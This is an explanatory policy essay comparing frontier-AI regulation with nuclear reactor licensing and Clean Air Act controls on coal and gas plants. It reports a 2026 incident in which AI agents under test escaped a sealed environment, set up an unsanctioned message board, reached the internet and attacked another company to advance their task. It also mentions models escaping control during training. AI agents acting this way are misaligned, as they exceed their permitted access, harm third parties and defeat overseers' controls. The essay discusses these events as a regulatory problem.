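# Regulating Advanced AI on the Model of Nuclear and Fossil-Fuel Power

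## What are dual-use energy technologies, and why is AI compared with them?

Nuclear reactors and plants that burn coal or gas generate most of the world's electricity. Both can also do great harm, and for decades governments have allowed them to operate under two very different sets of rules. In recent years politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies have looked to nuclear regulation for ideas on governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). In 2019 Bill Gates called nuclear technology and AI "both promising and dangerous". *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, quotes his remark before arguing against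 the comparison.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

People who compare AI with nuclear technology often call both "dual-use", which strictly means having both civil and military uses. Nuclear power is the standard example, since the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb typically uses uranium with around 90 per cent.

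In the wide sense, a dual-use technology is one whose ordinary use brings both large benefits and large harms. Nuclear power fits this meaning too, and so does fossil-fuel generation. A coal plant is dual-use only in this wide sense because, although armies use oil for fuel, owning a coal plant brings nobody closer to a weapon.

Frontier AI is dual-use in both senses. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them and criminals exploit them, and soldiers and office workers can use the same model. The civil and military uses are close. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article for the security-policy site War on the Rocks, gives the example of Anthropic, an AI company that lost a contract with the US Department of Defense after it stood by its concerns about the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance.

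Writers on AI switch between the two meanings, sometimes within one text. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a survey by the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025), introduces AI as dual-use because it could bring vast benefits and great harm, and later discusses how inspectors might tell civilian AI systems from military ones. The two meanings call for different rules. Accountants and inspectors keep uranium out of bombs by tracking the material, while engineers work to prevent reactor meltdowns, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

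### How the plants work and what harm they do

A nuclear power plant makes electricity by boiling water. In the reactor core, neutrons split uranium-235 atoms, and each split releases heat and two or three more neutrons, which go on to split other atoms. Operators keep this chain reaction steady with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Water carries the heat away, and steam drives a turbine that turns a generator.

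The main danger comes after the reactor stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat. At first this heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, or roughly 200 megawatts for a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. The heat falls below 1 per cent of full power within a day, but if cooling fails in the meantime, the fuel can melt, and if the surrounding structures also fail, radioactive iodine and caesium escape. Fukushima Daiichi failed in this way in 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to its cooling systems. At Chernobyl in 1986, by contrast, the chain reaction itself ran out of control and blew the reactor apart.

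A coal plant also makes steam, by burning powdered coal in a boiler. A modern gas plant burns gas in a turbine much like a jet engine, then uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Both types of plant cause harm through their chimney emissions during normal operation. Coal smoke contains sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, mercury and fine particles that people breathe deep into their lungs, and it raises rates of heart and lung disease. Gas burns much more cleanly, though it still produces nitrogen oxides. Both fuels give off carbon dioxide, which warms the climate.

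A nuclear reactor does little harm in most years, but it can do enormous harm in one place within a week, and the cause is then obvious to everyone. A coal plant does some harm every day across hundreds of kilometres. Doctors can't trace a particular patient's illness to a particular plant, so the deaths show up only in statistics.

Forecasts about AI include both sudden and gradual harms. Gibbons lists help with biological weapons and cyberattacks on key infrastructure, which would cause sudden, concentrated damage. The same list includes the spread of false information, which does its damage gradually, as do petty fraud and bad automated decisions. Regulators therefore have reason to study nuclear power for how to prevent rare disasters and fossil fuels for how to limit everyday harm, since either model alone would teach them little about the other problem.

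*Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), gives another reason not to think only of sudden disaster. It warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's most dangerous moments. In its title, the commentary compares the threat more closely to nuclear winter, the slower climatic aftermath of a nuclear war.

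The comparison with AI is rough for both nuclear power and fossil fuels. Reactor engineers can learn from a handful of severe accidents, but there is no record of AI catastrophes against which to check an estimate. The harms of fossil fuels are not only everyday ones, because countless small emissions add up to climate change, which could be catastrophic. Everyday AI harms might also add up, and regulators who assessed one product at a time would miss the cumulative effect.

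### Rules before harm and remedies after it

A government can set conditions on a dangerous activity before anyone gets hurt, through design standards, emission limits, inspections and licences (permissions that a regulator must give before an activity starts, and can suspend or withdraw). Or it can wait until harm occurs, then make the person responsible pay damages or fines, or prosecute them. The threat of these consequences also encourages care beforehand, and the government does not need to know in advance which precautions are right.

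Holding companies liable after harm occurs works badly for both nuclear and coal plants, but for different reasons. A severe reactor accident can cost more than the plant's owner is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest where the damage is greatest. A coal plant's owner could often afford to pay, but a patient with heart disease cannot show whose smoke caused it. Governments therefore came to rely heavily on rules set in advance for both industries. AI might present both difficulties, since a company could be too small to pay for a catastrophe it caused, and AI could also cause millions of small harms that nobody can trace to a particular model.

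Five public bodies do much of this work in the energy cases:

- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors.
- The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on air pollution from power plants and shares their enforcement with the states.
- The US Department of Energy funds energy research and looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile, and leaves the licensing of commercial reactors to the NRC.
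- The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology, publishes safety standards and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it licenses no reactors.

An earlier disaster may still be what prompts a rule that applies before harm occurs. *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, notes that the physicist Alvin Weinberg called for nuclear regulation before a US Senate committee in December 1945, four months after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wartime secrecy had ruled out an earlier public debate. The commentary expresses hope that AI can be regulated sooner because people discuss it openly. But it acknowledges that AI misuse is harder to see than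 a meltdown, since it could happen in any ordinary office.

### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

The fullest survey of writing that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation is by Hatz, of Uppsala University. It covers 43 works and sorts them into four problem areas.

One group of works covers the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control after World War II. Some are about the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret. Others are about the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The plan failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance.

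Another group deals with rivalry between states. It includes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage its systems. It also includes a model of technology races in which investment in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

A third group of works covers international institutions and treaties. They usually propose an "IAEA for AI", and the difficulty is usually in verifying compliance. Several suggest that governments should track advanced computer chips much as they track uranium.

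The remaining works are about domestic safety regulation and use nuclear power plants, rather than nuclear weapons, as the model. They look at how the NRC and the US aviation regulator oversee companies, how developers could show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, how nuclear liability law assigns the costs of an accident, and how operators report near-misses. Hatz describes this literature as relatively new and quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks.

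Critics of the nuclear analogy usually point out that AI is software and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, that it changes fast, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the criticism misses how researchers use the comparison, which doesn't require a nuclear policy to work for AI. Sometimes they borrow concepts such as deterrence, which help them describe a rivalry precisely even where the details differ. They also draw warnings from cases like the Baruch Plan, which shows that a proposal can fail if a rival sees it as a trap. And sometimes they use the history to make bold options respectable, because serious people once proposed putting nuclear technology under international control.

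Kluth's newspaper column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* borrows a concept from nuclear strategy by comparing the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The strategist Thomas Schelling applied the same logic to nuclear crises. It draws attention to accident and miscalculation, which a simple story about two rational rivals leaves out.

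The survey's argument is convincing within its limits, but Hatz's selection of the 43 works favours it. Each work had to draw explicitly on the nuclear domain and make recommendations for AI, so the sample would exclude an author who looked at nuclear history and found nothing worth recommending. The survey therefore shows that researchers find the analogy useful, but not that their recommendations would work. Hatz also searched only for nuclear lessons, so the survey omits the long experience of regulating smoke from coal and gas plants.

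### Where the weapons analogy misleads

The sharpest recent criticism is of the comparison with nuclear weapons. Gibbons finds some value in the comparison because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model. But voters elect presidents and Congress can impeach them, while AI executives answer to investors.

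The comparison also fits poorly when it comes to what the US military calls "surety", the duty to keep weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armies guard warheads to keep everyone else away from them, while AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as possible. In War on the Rocks, Gibbons gives the July 2026 Hugging Face incident as an example. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment set up an unsanctioned message board, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, another company, to get information for their task. Gibbons concludes that surety looks much harder to achieve for AI than for warheads.

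A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* argues that the analogy also overstates how well nuclear controls have worked. Several states gave up weapons programmes because of American pressure or high costs, but determined ones such as India, Pakistan and North Korea still built the bomb. The essay adds that inspectors can trace nuclear material far better than the components of AI, and that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Minval Politika carried the essay in Russian, and Digi24 summarised it in Romanian in *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*.

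Elisabeth Röhrlich of the University of Vienna, who has written a history of the IAEA, argues that nuclear history offers lessons for AI but no blueprint. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay for a research centre at RWTH Aachen University, she calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima in 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Building the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade, and Eisenhower's proposal for it was also an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology and shape the new world order. Röhrlich also rejects the common claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Most proliferation crises were arguments about where that line lay, and governments settled it by negotiation.

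This criticism applies less to power plants than it first seems. Private companies own most American reactors and sell the electricity for profit, so the objection that AI is a commercial business is mostly irrelevant here. A power company sells electricity to everyone but keeps the reactor behind a fence, which is roughly what an AI company does when customers use a model over the internet and the model stays on the company's computers. The similarity ends when a company publishes the model itself for anyone to download, since people can then copy it and nobody can recall it. Two other objections still apply in full. A reactor has one job, so engineers can list the ways it can fail, but there is no such short list for a general-purpose model, and software changes faster than any power station.

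The power-plant comparison also suits domestic regulation, where much of the work may have to happen. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

### A test for transfer

AI resembles nuclear power in some ways and differs in others, so arguments over whether AI "is like" nuclear power tend to be inconclusive. It is more useful to examine one rule at a time and ask what problem the rule solves, what condition it depends on, and whether AI meets that condition.

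Reactor licensing aims to prevent large releases of radioactivity, because no later payment can undo them. It depends on a plant too big to run in secret, a design that changes little between inspections, and some agreement about what counts as failure. The large data centres where companies train frontier AI models meet the first condition. Models that change every few months fit the second poorly, and experts still dispute what would count as an unacceptable failure.

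A limit on sulphur dioxide protects people downwind from harm that the plant's owner can ignore, and it depends on a gas that instruments can measure at the chimney. Misinformation from AI has no single point where it can be measured and no agreed unit. But the measurements for coal plants also had to be introduced. When Congress set up a national programme to cut sulphur dioxide in 1990, it required power plants to install monitors that measure emissions continuously. Where AI does not meet a condition that a rule depends on today, a government or a company might be able to create that condition.

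## What must a nuclear operator show before it may run a reactor?

Before loading any fuel, an American company that wants to run a power reactor has to persuade the NRC that the plant will be safe enough. The burden of proof is on the company, so the NRC can refuse if there is a gap in the evidence, without showing that anything would go wrong.

### From an empty site to a running plant

Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* reports that 98 per cent of the plants now running got their licences in two steps, under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. The company first applies for a construction permit. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, it must submit a safety analysis report that describes the proposed design and the site and analyses hypothetical accidents. NRC staff examine the site, including its population, geology and water, and assess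 how the plant would respond if something broke. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, does its own review. The law requires a public hearing, and members of the public can ask to take part as full parties.

A construction permit allows a company to build a reactor but does not guarantee an operating licence. In 1961 three trade unions asked the Supreme Court to overturn a construction permit because the regulator had not yet made a definitive finding that the reactor would be safe to operate. They argued that officials would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent so much on the plant. The Court let construction go ahead because the company was building at its own risk and the regulator could not take the investment into account later. According to an older NRC brochure, about 100 plants began licensing but did not complete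 it, for various reasons.

To get the operating licence, the company files a final safety analysis report that contains the finished design and the procedures for normal operation and emergencies. The staff and the advisory committee review the plant again, but this time there is a hearing only if someone with an interest in the outcome asks for one.

The licence comes with technical specifications, a long set of limits on how the operator may run the plant. They include maximum temperatures and pressures, a timetable for testing safety equipment, and a list of equipment that must work while the reactor runs. Typically, if one of the two emergency cooling trains in a pressurised-water reactor fails a test, the operator has 72 hours to repair it. If it isn't fixed by then, the operator must shut the reactor down within six hours, even if the other train works.

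Operators may change a plant without asking the NRC as long as the change stays within the limits of the safety analysis. They must ask first if, for example, the change would make a known accident noticeably more likely or could cause a kind of accident that the analysis doesn't cover.

A first operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. At renewal the operator must show how it will manage ageing in long-lived parts such as the reactor vessel, buried pipes, cables and concrete. Several plants have permission to run for 80 years.

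The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, immediately if safety requires it, without waiting for an accident. In March 1979 it closed five plants because engineers had found an error in the computer program that calculated whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. Nothing had broken, but the operators could no longer show that the pipes were strong enough.

The Trump administration wants faster licensing. New hearing rules apply to cases the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, and the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) gives the usual schedule for construction permits and operating licences as 18 months. Another rule would limit the advisory committee to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop licence renewals from being sent to it automatically. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that this rule takes effect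 in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

### What "adequate protection" means

The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the NRC grants a licence when it has "reasonable assurance" that the plant will provide it. Neither phrase has a numerical threshold. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant which meets its detailed regulations is adequately safe. A federal court accepted this approach in *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), a case about the Maine Yankee plant. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, the NRC did not have to make a finding of reasonable assurance independent of its safety regulations and environmental review.

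The courts have been stricter about letting the NRC consider costs. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule under which it would weigh costs against benefits before ordering safety changes to existing plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987).

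As the judges read the Act, the NRC must ignore cost both when it decides what adequate protection requires and when it applies that standard to a particular plant. It may also order improvements beyond adequate protection, and may weigh the costs of those as strictly as it likes. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to follow this reading, and the court upheld the new version in 1989.

The court relied partly on a 1973 decision, also about Maine Yankee. In that decision, the regulator refused to accept a plant's benefits as an excuse for its risks, reasoning that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed".

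The court acknowledged that adequate protection allows some risk, so someone still has to decide how much. Officials probably consider cost when they make that choice. The ruling stops an owner from arguing that it can't afford to meet the standard, but a judge would struggle to tell whether a regulator had considered cost when setting it.

### One accident, layer by layer

Much of the safety analysis concerns design-basis accidents, a fixed list of accidents that the plant must withstand without releasing dangerous amounts of radioactivity. The best known is a large loss of coolant. The designer of a pressurised-water reactor assumes that the biggest pipe in the cooling circuit breaks in two, that the plant loses its outside electricity supply, and that an important piece of safety equipment fails.

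Protection starts with the pipe, which manufacturers make from tough steel. Inspectors examine the welds, and instruments detect small leaks, which often come before a rupture. If the pipe breaks anyway, water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure flashes into steam, and most of it leaves the reactor within half a minute. Sensors detect the falling pressure and trigger the control rods. Losing the water also makes the chain reaction die away, because the reaction depends on water to slow the neutrons down.

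The fuel still gives off heat, so the plant has to get water back into the core. Once the reactor's pressure drops far enough, tanks under gas pressure empty into it without pumps or electricity. Diesel generators start within seconds and power the emergency pumps, which come in duplicate sets in case one fails. The company has to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 1,204°C (2,200°F). Above roughly that temperature, the metal reacts quickly with steam, producing more heat and explosive hydrogen.

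If the tubes fail, a steel-lined concrete building with walls about a metre thick holds in the steam and radioactive material, while sprays cool the air inside. Local authorities have plans to shelter or evacuate people within about 16 kilometres of the plant.

Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for several layers of protection, arranged so that no single failure leads to disaster. The layers must be truly independent, because one event can otherwise disable several of them. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out cooling pumps and most of the backup generators. The list of accidents a plant is designed to withstand can also mislead. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, causing a small leak, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency water. About half the core melted, though the containment building held. Regulators now supplement the list with probabilistic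 risk assessment, which covers far more accident sequences.

### Part 53 and the British safety case

In 1989 the NRC created a second route, Part 52, because companies feared spending heavily on a plant and then failing to get permission to run it, according to NEI, the industry's trade association. Under Part 52, the NRC issues one combined licence to build and run the plant before construction starts. Before loading fuel, the company must pass the inspections and tests specified in the licence, and opponents can get a hearing at that point only by showing that the plant fails them. A company can also get approval for a site before choosing a reactor, or for a standard design before choosing a site.

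Parts 50 and 52 were developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, and many of their rules name particular equipment. A reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt has no metal tubes to keep below 1,204°C, so its designer has to ask for exemptions. Part 53 is an optional third route for any type of reactor. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Designers have more freedom in how they meet the safety targets, but Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* warns that they must build robust risk models to prove they meet them. NRC officials expect reviews of 18 months or less and perhaps half the application cost, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but no company has yet built a plant under Part 53.

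The older routes remain open but are also changing. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) says it may be the agency's most consequential in a generation. A separate new rule lets applicants reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has authorised. Critics told the NRC that this could bypass independent civilian oversight, and the agency replied that it would still review every application independently (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*).

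British regulators have long set goals and principles and required the operator to explain why its plant is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. The operator identifies the hazards, justifies its own limits and shows that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. American regulators put more emphasis on proof that the operator has followed the rules, but American operators also write long safety analyses, and British operators also follow many technical standards.

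An operator must update its safety case as the plant's condition changes. In 2018, inspections at Hunterston B in Scotland found more cracks in one reactor's graphite core than the existing case allowed. EDF, the operator, kept the reactor shut until 2020, when the regulator accepted a new case and let it run for about six months.

Safety cases can also fail. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Safety cases depend on a regulator with the skill and time to look for flaws in the argument.

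### Proposals for licensing AI

No American law requires a licence to train or release a frontier AI model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how a licensing system might grow in stages. Companies would first notify the government before a large training run, later submit a safety case for the run, and eventually they might need approval to start it. Regulators could also use independent tests to decide whether to allow the release of a high-risk model. Belfield would use computing power to decide which models the rules cover, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

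The United States briefly had a notice rule under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order did not require any specific test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

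Some politicians now want much more. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework for a National AI Charter Act, modelled on the supervision of national banks, but has not introduced it as a bill. It would require every AI company to have a federal charter and high-risk systems to be approved before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

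It is still unclear what an AI safety case would contain. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested four kinds of argument: that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even where it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but developers are losing the ability to make that argument. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. The developer of such a model has to rely on controls, which failed in the Hugging Face incident.

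### What existing law requires instead

The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach that level. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

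The developer does not need permission to release the model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate the model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised to send the Commission a report before release, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. This report is close to a safety case, but the company does not have to wait for the Commission's response before releasing the model.

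California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A developer needs neither state's approval to train or release a model.

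Advanced AI has no equivalent federal statute. The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws.

Officials have nevertheless begun to control some releases informally. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote in Persuasion in 2026 that the Commerce Department had cleared Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a group of "trusted partners", and that OpenAI had limited a new model to organisations the government approved. He could not tell who had the final say over AI rules, or on what basis.

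The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House in July, would not create a licence for models either. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The burden of proof would therefore fall on the government, whereas a reactor company must itself show that its reactor is safe. Under Anthropic's draft bill, officials could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

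The FRONTIER Act also treats benefits very differently from nuclear law. It defines a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it, so a very useful model could be allowed to pose a danger that would rule out a less useful one. The Maine Yankee decision rejected that reasoning for reactors. The reasoning has some merit for a technology that might speed up medical research, but nobody has a reliable estimate of either the benefits or the risk, and optimism about the benefits could justify almost any level of risk.

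The bill may change. Trahan, one of its two lead authors, is reworking it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The case against a licensing body

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts that AI needs some regulation but opposes licensing. He argues that a general-purpose technology creates too wide a range of risks for one body to handle. He also thinks a licensing body would concentrate too much power and face political pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents. He prefers transparency rules, government testing for national-security risks, and private organisations that check companies' safety claims.

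The scope objection is weaker than it looks. The NRC licenses only the part of the electricity business that can release radioactivity, not everything people do with electricity. An AI licence could likewise cover a short list of catastrophic risks, and Ball's own examples of the most serious ones (cyberattacks, biological weapons and long-range autonomous systems) would be a reasonable start. Other regulators would still have to deal with fraud, bad medical advice and other harms.

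Fukuyama suspects that AI needs a specialised regulator because it differs so much from other industries. He thinks Congress made a mistake when it put trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission, an agency built to regulate railways. He also warns that handing the government's work to private bodies could let big companies capture the system. He does not mention Ball, but this warning counts against Ball's alternative. But he admits that the government badly lacks expertise in AI, and a licensing body without expertise would either approve everything or hold everything up.

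Ball's worry about power is harder to answer. An agency with published standards, hearings and court review would be more accountable than the informal approval process of 2026. Yet the NRC has all three, and a single executive order in May 2025 set off a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and narrowed the role of its independent advisers. A president could order similar changes at an AI regulator, whether to loosen its rules or to punish a company he disliked.

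### Licensing something that keeps changing

Engineers can calculate how hot a reactor's fuel will get after a pipe breaks, but nobody can calculate what a language model will do when a customer connects it to a company's email, bank account and software. Developers also retrain their models, give them new tools and run many copies together, and any of these changes can invalidate an earlier safety assessment.

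The nuclear rule on plant changes is a partial answer because it requires new approval for any change that could cause an accident outside the original analysis. The FRONTIER Act similarly counts the computing power from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it may require a developer to publish a new risk report after releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or adding a significant feature. But an AI developer has no list of analysed accidents to check a change against, so it would have to test the changed model and rely on those tests being good enough. The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a change in how a model is deployed, so an upgrade kept for internal use might not count.

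The British approach suits AI best of the nuclear approaches. Part 50 depends on detailed technical rules that nobody yet knows how to write for AI, and Part 53 depends on risk models that AI developers don't have. A safety case can be limited to one model with particular tools, controls and users, and it can expire when any of those change. AI developers might then need a new case every few months, which would strain any regulator.

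The start of a large training run corresponds to the construction permit. The company is about to spend a great deal of money and can offer only a plan and a forecast of the model's abilities. A regulator could reasonably ask for notice and a preliminary safety case, and could warn the developer that it proceeds at its own risk, as the Supreme Court warned the reactor company in 1961. The comparison weakens as training goes on. A half-built reactor has no fuel in it, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training is complete.

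Internal use corresponds to the operating licence, because this is when the model starts doing real work with access to tools and the company's computers. Jayapal's framework would require approval only later, before release. That would have been too late for the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents that OpenAI was still testing.

Releasing a model to customers is more like amending an operating licence to allow a new use. The developer would have to show that its controls still work when strangers try to break them. No nuclear permit is a useful comparison for publishing the model's weights. The NRC can order an operator to shut down a reactor years after licensing it, but a regulator would have to treat approval to publish weights as permanent.

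## Why may fossil-fuel plants run although their pollution kills people?

American coal plants don't have to prove that they are safe before they run. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, regulators limit particular pollutants, and a plant that stays within its limits may operate even if its smoke kills people downwind. Anyone who thinks a limit is too loose has to persuade the EPA, Congress or a court to tighten it, and the plant keeps running in the meantime. By contrast, the five reactors that the NRC closed in 1979 were not allowed to keep running while questions about their safety were settled.

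Congress could hardly have applied the nuclear test to coal, since every coal plant would have failed it and coal supplied almost half of the country's electricity in 1970, so it chose to reduce the damage gradually.

### How many people coal plants have killed

The most detailed American estimate comes from *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, which Lucas Henneman and colleagues published in the journal *Science* in 2023. They studied fine particles that form in the air from sulphur dioxide. They estimated how much of this pollution reached people in different places each year, using emissions data from 480 coal-fired generating units and a model of how the wind spreads the particles. They then compared these estimates with death records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, covering 650 million person-years (one person followed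 for one year) between 1999 and 2020.

"Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation" attributed 460,000 deaths to fine particles from coal plants. Deaths averaged more than 43,000 a year from 1999 to 2007 and had dropped to about 1,600 by 2020, as owners installed equipment to remove sulphur and closed many plants, often because gas had become cheaper. The coal particles appeared about twice as deadly as fine particles in general, which suggests that earlier estimates based on average particles were too low.

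The study is observational, so people who live downwind of coal plants may differ from others in ways the researchers did not fully capture. The researchers also had to model what people breathed. On the other hand, they left out everyone outside Medicare and the damage from mercury and carbon dioxide. Even if the total were wrong by a wide margin, it would still far exceed the deaths from all accidents at American nuclear plants.

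### Limits on the air and limits on the chimney

The Clean Air Act works partly by having the EPA set standards for six common pollutants in outdoor air. Each standard is the highest concentration that still protects public health "with an adequate margin of safety". Truckers and other businesses challenged tighter standards for ozone and fine particles, and in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) the Supreme Court held unanimously that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets them. Justice Scalia found nothing in the Act's text that allowed the agency to do so.

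The ruling left the EPA with a problem, since scientists have found no level of fine particles below which the harm clearly stops, and a standard of zero would shut down much of the economy. Justice Breyer wrote in a separate opinion that the Act does not require the EPA to remove every risk, and that the agency may consider which risks people ordinarily accept. The EPA therefore sets the standard above zero, knowing that some people will still die at that level, and it cannot cite cost to justify its choice.

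An air standard limits pollution in an area's air but doesn't bind any particular plant. Each state writes a plan to meet the standard and may consider cost when deciding who must cut emissions, so a county's air can exceed the limit for years while every plant there obeys the law. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The Trump administration tried to get rid of the new limit, but the D.C. Circuit refused to strike it down, as King reported in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (2026). Earthjustice's *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard* cites an estimate that 75 million people live in counties above the limit. Earthjustice, which helped defend the standard in court, adds that the EPA missed a February 2026 deadline for naming those areas, which must happen before the required cuts.

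Separate rules limit what plants emit from their chimneys. For new plants, the EPA bases the limit on what the best adequately demonstrated technology can achieve at a reasonable cost, and plants can meet it in any way they like. For toxic pollutants such as mercury, the EPA starts from what the cleanest existing plants already achieve. But the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that the agency must consider cost before deciding whether to regulate power plants' toxic emissions.

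These limits often apply to the rate of pollution rather than the total. In 2024 the EPA cut the particle limit for existing coal plants from 0.030 to 0.010 pounds per million British thermal units of heat from the fuel, and in February 2026 it reversed the change, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Rolls Back Mercury and Particle Limits for Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (2026). A typical 500-megawatt plant uses about 5,000 million of these units an hour, so the 0.030 limit allows roughly 150 pounds of particles an hour and the 0.010 limit roughly 50. Under either limit, a plant that runs twice as many hours is allowed to emit twice as much. The EPA (2026) expects the repeal of this and related 2024 changes to save $670 million in compliance costs.

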